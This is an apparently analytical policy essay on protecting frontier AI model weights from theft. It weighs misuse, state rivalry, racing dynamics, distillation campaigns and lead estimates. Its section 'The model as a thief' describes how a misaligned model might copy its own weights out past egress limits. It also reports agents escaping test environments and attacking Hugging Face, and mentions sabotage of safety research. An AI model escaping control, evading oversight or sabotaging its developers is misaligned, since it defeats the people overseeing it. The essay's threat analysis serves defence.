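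Tom's Hardware calculates that generating 100 million tokens on the rented cluster would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422, and suggests that cost may be the biggest obstacle for criminals. That figure is for a single stream of text. The cluster can produce many streams at once, so a thief with plenty of work would pay much less per token. In one of Anthropic's experiments, GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. Eight hours on the rented cluster costs about $240, and Zhipu's own service would have charged $20.40 for the work. Computing costs would deter a hobbyist who wanted to run a stolen model all day, but not a criminal group with a particular target.

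Biological misuse also requires laboratory work. The best public test of whether AI helps beginners do it is the randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Earlier studies of hands-on work were short or had ten participants or fewer. This trial was larger and used synthetic biology tasks that have both peaceful and dangerous uses. Hong and colleagues registered the design in advance and fixed their statistical analysis before they learned which participants had had AI help. The novices with AI help did not do significantly better on the main measure.

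That is real evidence against the fear that a chatbot turns an amateur into a weapon maker, especially since leading models were already outperforming experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. The trial does not exclude a modest benefit, and its models dated from mid-2025, about a year before Mythos 5. It also tested novices, so it does not contradict Anthropic's warning about well-resourced groups. The result carries over poorly to hacking, where the model can do most of the work itself, as it did in the eight-hour experiment. The misuse estimate should therefore rest more on cyberattacks than on amateur biology, at least until somebody repeats the trial with newer models.

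The strongest states already have skilled hackers and stocks of undisclosed software flaws. A stolen model would let them do more of the same work faster, but it would give them fewer new abilities than a criminal group would gain. Crime alone is therefore a fairly weak argument for SL4 and SL5, the levels meant to stop states, unless a state's copy later spreads. A copy might spread, since even the CIA lost control of its hacking tools.

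### A rival government with the same model

A government that steals a model can benefit from it without committing any further crime, by using it for intelligence analysis, weapons engineering, scientific research and ordinary software development. It would have these abilities as soon as it got the copy running. Whether this is a harm depends partly on whose side one takes, but the developer's own government would certainly consider it one, as would anyone who thinks sudden shifts in power make war more likely.

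A thief gains more from stolen weights the further behind it was. If China's best models trail by about four months, a theft gains China roughly four months in the areas where that estimate holds. A state with no leading AI developer of its own would gain far more, provided it had the chips. Chips limit China too, and Pukar Hamal, who runs the security company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that it lacks the most advanced ones. An intelligence agency or a weapons laboratory could run the model on a few clusters, but running it for a whole economy takes large data centres, so the military benefit would probably arrive well before the economic one.

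The thief could also use the model to help build its successor. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect frontier model development, because Anthropic worries about speeding up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards. A government with a stolen copy could run it without those classifiers and use it to improve its own AI programme from the first day.

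## If alignment is hard: estimating the lead and the caution that protection preserves

A government that speeds up its own AI programme with stolen weights also takes time away from the developer. If alignment is easy, the developer can spare that time. If alignment is harder, careful development takes longer, costs more or produces a weaker model than careless development. Writers on AI policy call that difference a safety tax. The case for protecting weights then rests on who can afford to pay it:

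1. A developer that stops to test a model for hidden goals, repair what it finds and test again moves more slowly than one that skips this work.
2. It can afford to be slower only while it is ahead. With a lead of seven months, it can spend six on precautions and still be first.
3. A rival that steals the weights wipes out most of that lead at once.
4. The developer then has to drop precautions or let the rival overtake it.
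5. Meanwhile the rival runs the stolen model without the developer's precautions.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues against racing using a simple model by Joe Carlsmith, which also helps show what a theft changes. Each developer has a capability frontier, the highest level of AI it has developed or deployed so far, and a safety range, the highest level it can develop or deploy safely. Capability research pushes up the frontier, and safety research extends the range. When the frontier is about to pass the range, the developer has to hold back until safety research catches up, and a lead over competitors gives it time to do so.

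Stealing a model's weights immediately raises the thief's capability frontier but does much less to extend its safety range. The thief gets the results of the alignment training along with the weights, but not the developer's records of the model's faults or the staff who found them.

The fourth step also requires the developer to know about the theft, or at least suspect it. A developer that has not noticed would keep to its plan, and the danger would come only from the thief until the thief's sudden progress revealed the theft.

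### Would a thief be careful?

Jeffrey Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, argued that a thief probably would not be cautious. Ladish runs Palisade Research, the nonprofit behind the Badllama work, and used to work on security at Anthropic. He pointed out that most plans for aligning advanced AI depend on a very cautious developer, as do most plans for AI control, which means getting useful work out of a model that may not be aligned. OpenAI's plan at the time was to have AI systems with roughly human abilities do alignment research. A developer under pressure might prefer to use the same systems to make AI more capable.

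Ladish then asked how likely it is that someone under enough pressure to hack a company and steal its model would carry out the company's safety plans. He called this a selection effect, since people willing to steal a model are probably less careful than average.

This argument is more convincing for criminals than for states. Intelligence services routinely steal secrets, so a decision to steal weights is weak evidence of how a country's engineers would treat them. A government also has its own reasons to avoid losing control of a powerful system. The comparison also matters less if the original developer is reckless.

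A better reason to worry applies whatever the holders' character. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that even people who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. Each additional holder of a dangerous model is therefore another chance for somebody to get it wrong. If two holders judge independently and each has a 10% chance of a disastrous misjudgement, the chance that at least one of them makes such a mistake is 19%. A thief who knows less about the model than its maker probably has a higher chance of misjudging it.

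### Why a close rival leads to less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical model of why a developer with a close rival would cut its precautions. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

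A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the top two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can win only by setting its safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, the second team can win with a safety level just under s − Δ, which is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, which the second team values at s × (1 − e). The second team does better by overtaking when s − Δ is larger than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s being larger than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1, because a higher level would give its rival a reason to cut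 precautions and win.

A closer rival can overtake with a smaller cut in safety, so the leader chooses less safety too. The model measures capability and safety in the same units, so a lead of 0.7 equals 70% of what a team gains by dropping every precaution. Between bitter enemies (e = 1), a leader with this lead chooses a safety level of 0.7, and the chance of disaster is 30%. If a theft cuts the lead to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 90%. At e = 0.5, the same theft raises it from zero to 80%. Lower hostility therefore reduces the risk much more when the lead is long than when it is very short.

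Armstrong and colleagues also used the model to compare three situations: teams know nobody's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. The danger is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability. For two bitter enemies whose capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the model gives a chance of disaster of zero in the first situation, 33% in the second and 42% in the third. A team that cannot tell whether the race is close prepares for an average race, while a team that sees a rival right behind it cuts its precautions. When enmity is low and capability counts for little compared with risk-taking, though, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

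A theft shortens the lead and lets the thief know exactly how good the leader's model is. If the leader detects the theft, it also knows roughly what the thief has. A theft may also bring in a new competitor, such as a state with no leading developer of its own. In the example where both teams know both capabilities, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 53%. However, Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can interfere with the trust that rivals need to reach agreements.

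These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes one race with one winner, while real developers release a series of AI models and can learn from small failures. It also leaves out theft, so treating a theft as a sudden fall in Δ extends the model. The model is better evidence that shorter leads reduce safety than it is of how much they reduce it.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on whether people behave this way. Paired participants chose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player one step forward. An Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the risk of a setback if they won or tied. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a fixed chance of being the last.

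Neither of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance held. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The result in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices. The clearest pattern in that analysis was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe right after their opponent had.

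The evidence that being ahead makes people careful is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way. The experiment therefore gives more support to the fear that a leader would copy a reckless thief than to the hope that a leader would use a long lead to be careful. Setbacks in the game also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt many people who had no say in it.

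### How long the leads are

Several organisations have estimated how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, and how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI uses an index that combines results from many tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gave its estimate in a 2026 podcast episode about China's AI industry.

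| Who trails whom | Estimated gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models behind American ones, in 2026 | About six and a half months | 80,000 Hours |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones at hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |

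AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using other organisations' data, gives a gap of four to eight months for open-weight models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US government's measurements of hacking ability over time show Chinese models improving but consistently behind.

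A small gap in performance can take months to close, so the evidence above may be compatible with the 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models in Stanford's AI Index, as reported in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Converting a performance gap into time is not simple. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open-weight and closed models at 8 points on its index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Yet by Epoch AI's measure the average lag was four months. An error of a few months would matter a great deal to a developer that planned to spend five months on safety.

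The estimates also miss some of the lead because they compare only models that are public or available for testing. A developer may have a better model that it has not released, and a thief who stole it would gain more than the table shows.

The leads over China come partly from chips. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and researchers estimate that on computing power alone China should be about 13 months behind. Distillation helps explain why the real gap is about half that. Even perfect weight security would therefore leave a lead well short of 13 months.

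A bigger problem for the argument is that a developer's closest rival is often in its own country. On Epoch AI's index in the spring of 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were about three points apart, less than half the average gap between open-weight and closed models. A developer seven months ahead of China but one month ahead of an American rival would lose its lead if it alone spent six months on precautions. Protecting its weights from China therefore preserves time that it can use only if its American rivals slow down too.

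A lead can also encourage haste. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials who think this way could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they see falling behind a rival as unacceptable.

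### Seven months of lead and five of safety work

Suppose a developer is seven months ahead of its nearest serious rival, and making its next model safe takes five months of work that doesn't make the model more capable. If no one steals the model weights, the developer can do all of that work and still be two months ahead.

Now suppose the rival steals the weights and the developer's lead falls to one month, the time the rival needs to get the model running and catch up with recent improvements. If the developer does all five months of safety work, it ends up four months behind a rival that has probably skipped that work. If it does only one month, it stays level with the rival but releases a model with four months of safety work undone.

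The amount of caution that protection preserves is then:

caution preserved = (p₀ − p₁) × (months of safety work without a theft − months of safety work after one)

As in the misuse estimate, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of theft without and with the protection. If protection cuts the chance of theft from 30% to 10%, it preserves 0.2 × (5 − 1), or 0.8 months of safety work on average. This average reflects a one-in-five chance of preserving four months.

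The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the initial lead is four months, the developer can fit in only four of the five months of safety work even without a theft, and the average falls to 0.6. Protection preserves nothing if the developer was only ever going to spend one month on safety, or if a domestic rival is one month behind and will not slow down.

How quickly the lead recovers after a theft also depends on the thief's chips. If the thief can improve the model at only half the developer's pace, the lead grows by half a month every month, so a lead that theft cut from five months to one would take eight months to recover. A theft would then do the most damage just before the safety work was due, when the lead would have little time to recover.

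*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario with similar numbers. In mid-2026, China's leading developer is about six months behind the American company OpenBrain. In February 2027, China steals OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-2, and the sense of an arms race grows. The American president orders retaliatory cyberattacks, which do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. China has too few chips to make full use of the stolen model and progresses at half OpenBrain's pace. By August it is two months behind, and American officials prefer to increase their lead rather than negotiate a treaty.

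Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and offered the story as their best guess rather than a recommendation. Because they chose its events, it is not evidence that a real theft would have these effects. It does illustrate how a theft might shorten a lead and also harden attitudes, an effect the calculation above leaves out.

### When a few months are not enough

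The example belongs to the intermediate case, where five months of work can decide whether a model is safe. Protection has its largest effect on alignment in this case, since a theft at the wrong moment could cause a disaster that would not otherwise happen.

In the hardest case, a developer could use all of a 14-month lead, the top of Epoch AI's range, for safety work and still end up with an unsafe model. A theft would then mostly change who built the unsafe system first. To get much more time, the governments of the leading countries would have to agree to pause or limit development, and each would want proof that the others were complying.

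*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examined how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance. It concluded that many checks were probably feasible given enough political will, although most of the methods needed years of research first. Inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Checking that those chips were not training a large model would be harder.

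Some agreements would also restrict how countries use models they already have, for example by requiring developers to follow an approved safety plan. Inspectors would then need to know about every running copy and monitor it. Scher and Thiergart thought this was difficult, but saw promise in using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. This fails if a copy exists outside the data centre, because inspectors might find every declared copy following the rules while an undeclared one did whatever its holder wanted.

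Some pauses could therefore still be verified after copies of a model have been stolen. A ban on training larger models depends mainly on tracking chips, and inspectors could enforce much of it without knowing where every copy was. But a stolen model that is good at AI research could help its holder prepare the next model in secret, and Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run. A pause depends more on knowing where existing models' weights are as those models become more useful for AI research.

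All of this helps only if governments want an agreement. If the chance of an agreement is 5%, weight security adds little through this route in the hardest case, however well it works. Racing may lower that chance further. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research, and would encourage secrecy that hinders public debate about the risks.

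Scher and Thiergart also describe how the United States could manage without a treaty for a while. If strong export controls on chips and very strong security around weights kept it ahead, its government could regulate its own developers without fear that the most advanced work would happen abroad. This would also deal with the domestic rival one month behind, because the rules would apply to both companies. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also recommends that the United States extend its lead over China, partly to gain time to manage risks and partly to gain leverage in negotiations. It also recommends developing technology to verify agreements between parties that do not trust each other.

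*Against racing to AGI* points out that faster development leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, so critics of racing have good reason to be suspicious of plans to extend a lead. Protecting weights is one of the few ways to keep a lead without speeding up, because it doesn't make anyone's AI more capable. A rival government may still see the lead itself as a threat.

### The model as a thief

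The thefts discussed so far are by people or governments. If alignment is hard, the model itself might try to copy its weights to computers outside the developer's control, where nobody could correct it or switch it off.

An AI agent usually acts by sending commands to other software, and it does not automatically have access to the file of weights that produces its answers. To copy itself out, it would have to get permission to read the file, move it past the limits on outgoing traffic, and find chips elsewhere to run it on, just as a human thief would. Keeping the weights on few machines, capping outgoing traffic and requiring a second person's approval to read the file would therefore hinder the model too, while guards at the door and background checks would do little to stop it.

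In 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got out of their test environments and broke into other systems. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face needed considerable effort and the help of open-weight models to fend off the attack on it. Getting out of a test environment is much easier than stealing well-guarded weights, and an agent can do it while pursuing an assigned task, without having escape as a goal. Still, the incidents are good evidence that developers can be wrong about which barriers are secure.

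The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked research into how AI systems might attack the infrastructure that hosts them fifth for cost-effectiveness. They also ranked the design of security mechanisms that provably block specific dangerous actions, such as unauthorised copying, among the ten most important priorities. A developer that takes the risk seriously has to treat its own agents as possible insider threats, limiting their permissions and recording what they do, even though it uses them because they can work quickly and without much supervision.

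Security that keeps a model from escaping is worth most when alignment is hard, because an aligned model would not try to escape. But a misaligned model could do harm without escaping, by sabotaging safety research or hiding flaws in the code it writes for the developer, and securing the weights would not prevent this. A model far more capable than its developers might also find a way out that they had not thought of, so these barriers are more likely to help against the first models that try to escape than against much stronger later ones.

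An escaped copy would also undermine a treaty in a way that a stolen one might not. Under enough pressure, a government that stole a model could agree to delete it or let inspectors monitor it, but no government could promise that for a copy outside government control.

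## How capabilities spread without theft

A rival can shorten a developer's lead without stealing its weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three ways for a company with much less computing power to stay competitive. It can invent better methods faster than the leaders, copy their methods, or train on their models' output. Epoch AI thinks the leaders are probably better at inventing, since they can run more experiments and pay researchers more, so a weaker rival gains mostly from copying. Copying does not require stealing weights, so weight security can protect only the part of the lead that copying does not erase.

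### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions, records the answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. Much distillation is legitimate. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions, and OpenAI offers tools that let business customers train custom models this way.

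Politicians and developers often call it theft when a company distils a competitor's model without permission, but LawAI, a group that studies AI law, considers the term inaccurate. The distiller only sends queries to the developer's servers, as any customer would, and never accesses the weights.

Reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer, are the most valuable material for a distiller. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a November 2026 post, explains that these traces can contain information the final answer leaves out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore hide them from customers.

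A student model usually copies only part of its teacher's ability. Epoch AI compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that uses 37 billion of its weights at a time, with students trained on its output. On competition maths problems, R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI adds that distilled models may do well on particular tests but worse in general. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, writes in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the result depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power it has for training. The student may inherit none of the teacher's safety measures.

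### The accusations against six Chinese companies

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI said that six China-based companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names the six as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu).

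The agencies also described how the companies get around a ban on customers in China. They buy access through grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations", use cloud providers that forward their requests, and share premium subscriptions across teams. When a provider blocks one route, their software switches to another. They also test the answers in case the provider is deliberately degrading them.

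The agencies said Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card in June, and Kimi K3 was out by mid-July, when Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described how quickly K3 had closed the gap. If the agencies are right, the data probably went into the last stages of K3's training, and distillation can pass on some of a new model's ability within weeks.

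The agencies listed GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later updates to R1 and V3.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* covers a 30 September disclosure in which OpenAI traced the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent OpenAI 16,000 requests that followed a pattern for extracting hidden reasoning. OpenAI did not disclose how many succeeded. According to the same article, Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation.

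Outside researchers have also found suggestive evidence of distillation. A team that included researchers from the University of Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute gave several open-weight models 90 questions and the first few words of a closed model's reasoning. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports that Kimi K3 often continued the reasoning much as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol had. An American open-weight model and one from DeepSeek showed no such similarity to Claude, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation for K3. The researchers said, however, that their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

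In October, The Information, citing people with direct knowledge, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, V4.1-Flash 1017 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* stresses that nobody has published server logs, account records or training data that would confirm this. None of the three companies had confirmed the claim when that article was published.

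There is little reason to doubt that Chinese companies distil American models, though the Astra story may be wrong in its details. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate that the evidence of this was strong. It is less clear how much distillation helps them.

### How many months distillation is worth

80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models, equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. These figures are consistent if every doubling of computing power closes the gap by the same number of months. A sixteenfold American advantage is four doublings, and a fourfold gain makes up two of them. The estimate would therefore cut a 13-month gap to six and a half months, about what 80,000 Hours observes. But this attributes the whole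 difference to distillation and none to Chinese engineers' own ideas or methods they copied from published research.

Epoch AI reached a similar figure more cautiously. It guessed from what it called patchy evidence that distillation could make a company's computing power go several times further, though probably not ten times. Distillation takes little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. However, Epoch AI notes that good reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error, and a distiller still has to pay for that training.

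Sceptics think distillation helps less. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a frontier model's output gives a student model a good start in reasoning, but argues that cutting off access would not hold Chinese companies back much. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert gave a mixed assessment of the campaigns that Anthropic had reported. He thinks distillation can help developers catch up faster, but that most of it is fairly benign processing of existing data.

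The security agencies, by contrast, called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that MiniMax and Zhipu use far more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which would make little sense if they could simply copy other models. Most of these views are consistent with distillation saving one to six months.

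Distillation also makes stolen weights less useful to criminals because it improves the models they can download. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic says Zhipu extracted hacking abilities from leading American models to build GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that came close to Mythos Preview in hacking tests.

### What the defences have achieved

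In November, OpenAI reported large improvements in protecting its models' hidden reasoning. It tested the models with automated attackers that adapted to their responses. When the attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request, they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. When they tried to extract reasoning from the current request, their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. If real attackers did as well as OpenAI's, the 16,000 requests of the July campaign would have succeeded about 8,600 times at the 54.0% rate and about 32 times at the 0.2% rate.

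Anthropic estimated from real traffic in October that new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvested, including reasoning tokens, by 90 to 99%, as The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports. Anthropic restricted how reasoning traces can move between accounts and models, trained classifiers to spot extraction attempts, and banned tens of thousands of accounts.

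Both sets of figures are the companies' own measurements. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that nobody has independently audited Anthropic's figures and that they cover only its own platform. The range is also wide. If a distiller had been getting 100 billion useful tokens, a 90% cut would leave 10 billion, which is more than was enough to distil R1, while a 99% cut would leave 1 billion.

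Hiding the reasoning also protects some skills much better than others. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested several defences, and removing the reasoning was the only one that did much damage to the student model's maths, cutting its score from 67.8% to 31.4%. It did not hurt the student's coding.

OpenAI researchers trained copies of one student model on a teacher model's coding and defensive security work. Some copies saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while others saw what an ordinary user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After the first round of training, the copies with exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. After further reinforcement learning, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, they stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing tested. With less computing, the other copies did better.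 OpenAI took the results as support for protecting hidden reasoning. The results also suggest that much of a model's coding and security skill passes through the answers it has to give paying customers.

Attackers also adapt. After OpenAI's August fixes, the security firm Xint found a new way to recover hidden reasoning, and OpenAI blocked that method on 23 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. When Anthropic released a new model during a MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The sources behind the October story about Astra said that Anthropic's tighter controls had pushed Chinese companies towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. If that is true, one developer's defences may do little to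 protect the American lead while another good teacher model is available.

These defences also cost money. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue, and it now charges for some of the requests it blocks. It claims a false-positive rate below 0.1%, so it could still wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests.

### Ideas that fit in a conversation

Methods are even harder to contain, and they are very valuable. According to RAND's study of algorithmic insights, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. In principle, a rival that obtained a year's worth of these methods could match a given model with about a third of the computing power.

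RAND's SL2 benchmark bans weights from laptops, but a similar ban would be very hard to apply to ideas that engineers use every day. Outsiders can sometimes infer an idea from how the finished product behaves. A valuable idea can also be tiny. RAND's example is attention, the central mechanism of the transformer design that most language models use. Participants in RAND's expert workshop said an idea like that could leak in a casual conversation at a party.

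RAND counted 44 ways to steal insights, including six that were not on its list for weights, such as looking over someone's shoulder and drawing information out of former employees. It based its judgments on the views of 20 experts, who rated several of these routes feasible even for amateurs. RAND proposes splitting knowledge into compartments so that no employee sees everything, and it sets out five levels of protection that mirror the ones for weights. At the top level, researchers could work only at approved sites, might live on the premises and would face travel restrictions. RAND accepts that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2.

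Many insights spread legally. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and gossip, and a rival that sees a breakthrough learns that it is possible. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. But a rival still has to work out which ideas matter and then train a model, which might take another three months. The leaders also learn from their rivals by reading their papers and hiring their staff.

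### What only a theft delivers

None of these routes gives a rival the whole model, whereas a thief who copies the weights gets all of its abilities, including ones that a distiller never thought to ask about. RAND contrasts this with stealing an insight, which lets the thief build many models but is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the insights behind them.

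The difference is largest for abilities that the developer does not sell, such as Astra's full hacking abilities, because distillers can query only the version available to them. Even though OpenAI restricts these abilities, it worries that harmless coding answers also teach skills useful for attacks.

Rivals cannot distill a model that nobody outside the company can use. Epoch AI expects that leading developers could defeat distillation by keeping their most powerful models to themselves or to selected customers. The more they do so, the more of their lead rivals can close only by stealing weights, hiring staff or working out the methods themselves. A model's weights are therefore most worth protecting before release, when a developer under pressure to finish may be least willing to slow its researchers down with security measures.

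### A thief without enough chips

How much a thief gains depends on its computing power. Just Security, a law and policy publication, cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74% and China's at 14%. This ratio of about five to one is much lower than the sixteen to one that 80,000 Hours uses, so the size of China's disadvantage is uncertain. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* calls access to chips the most important ingredient in AI development, though Anthropic benefits from export controls that hold back its competitors.

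Stealing a model's weights spares the thief the cost of training it. Distillation saves less because the student model still has to be trained, and IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that large-scale distillation takes substantial computing power. Even with stolen weights, though, a thief short of computing power can test fewer ideas for the next model than the original developer can.

Renting servers makes the shortage of computing hardware less severe. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. A stolen frontier model would also fit in those suitcases. But a thief who used rented servers would have to trust their owner, and a government that wanted to limit the damage from a theft could try to block such rentals.

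### Discounting the seven months

In the earlier example, a developer is seven months ahead, needs five months for safety work, and would be only one month ahead after a theft. Protection that cuts the chance of theft from 30% to 10% preserves 0.8 months of safety work on average. Now suppose distillation and copied methods shorten the lead whether or not anyone steals the weights. A thief with few chips might also take longer to use its copy, leaving the developer two months ahead after the theft.

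| Lead without a theft | Safety work the developer can do | Average preserved if a theft leaves 1 month | Average preserved if a theft leaves 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5 months | 0.8 months | 0.6 months |
| 5 months | 5 months | 0.8 months | 0.6 months |
| 3.5 months | 3.5 months | 0.5 months | 0.3 months |
| 2 months | 2 months | 0.2 months | 0 |

In this example, losing the first two months of the lead doesn't reduce the benefit, because the developer had two months to spare. Each further month lost reduces it by 0.2. If a theft would leave a lead of one month, weight security keeps a little over 60% of its original value when the other routes take half the lead, and a quarter when they take five of the seven months.

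Whether to apply the discount depends on where the seven months come from. A measured gap, such as Epoch AI's average since 2023, already reflects copying during that period, so applying the discount would count it twice. The discount should apply to a lead estimated from chips alone, or to a measured lead expected to shrink as copying improves. A 50% discount on the chip-based lead of 13 months still leaves six and a half months, enough for all five months of safety work.

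A developer can also recover some of the lost months by having a better model that it hasn't released. Suppose its released models are three and a half months ahead and its unreleased model is another three months ahead. Its real lead is then six and a half months, and the value of protecting the weights returns to 0.8. This holds only while the methods behind the unreleased model stay inside the company.

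## When protecting weights does little or does harm

The months of lead that protection preserves are useful only if the developer uses them for safety work and nobody reacts to the protection by doing something worse than stealing, and either condition can fail. The strong claim, that V is positive however hard alignment is, is also easier to refute than it looks. V already subtracts costs, so protection that achieves nothing has a negative V, and an expensive measure can make the claim false without causing any harm.

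### A careless developer

If alignment is hard, the most dangerous copy of a model may be the one its developer holds. A reckless developer can cause a disaster with weights nobody has stolen, and so can a careful one whose model has hidden goals. OpenAI's own agents carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, with no thief involved. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech's Current Harms*, an opinion piece, lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as developers whose models entered networks without authorisation. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, warned in November that people could lose control of self-improving AI if the industry stays on its "default path".

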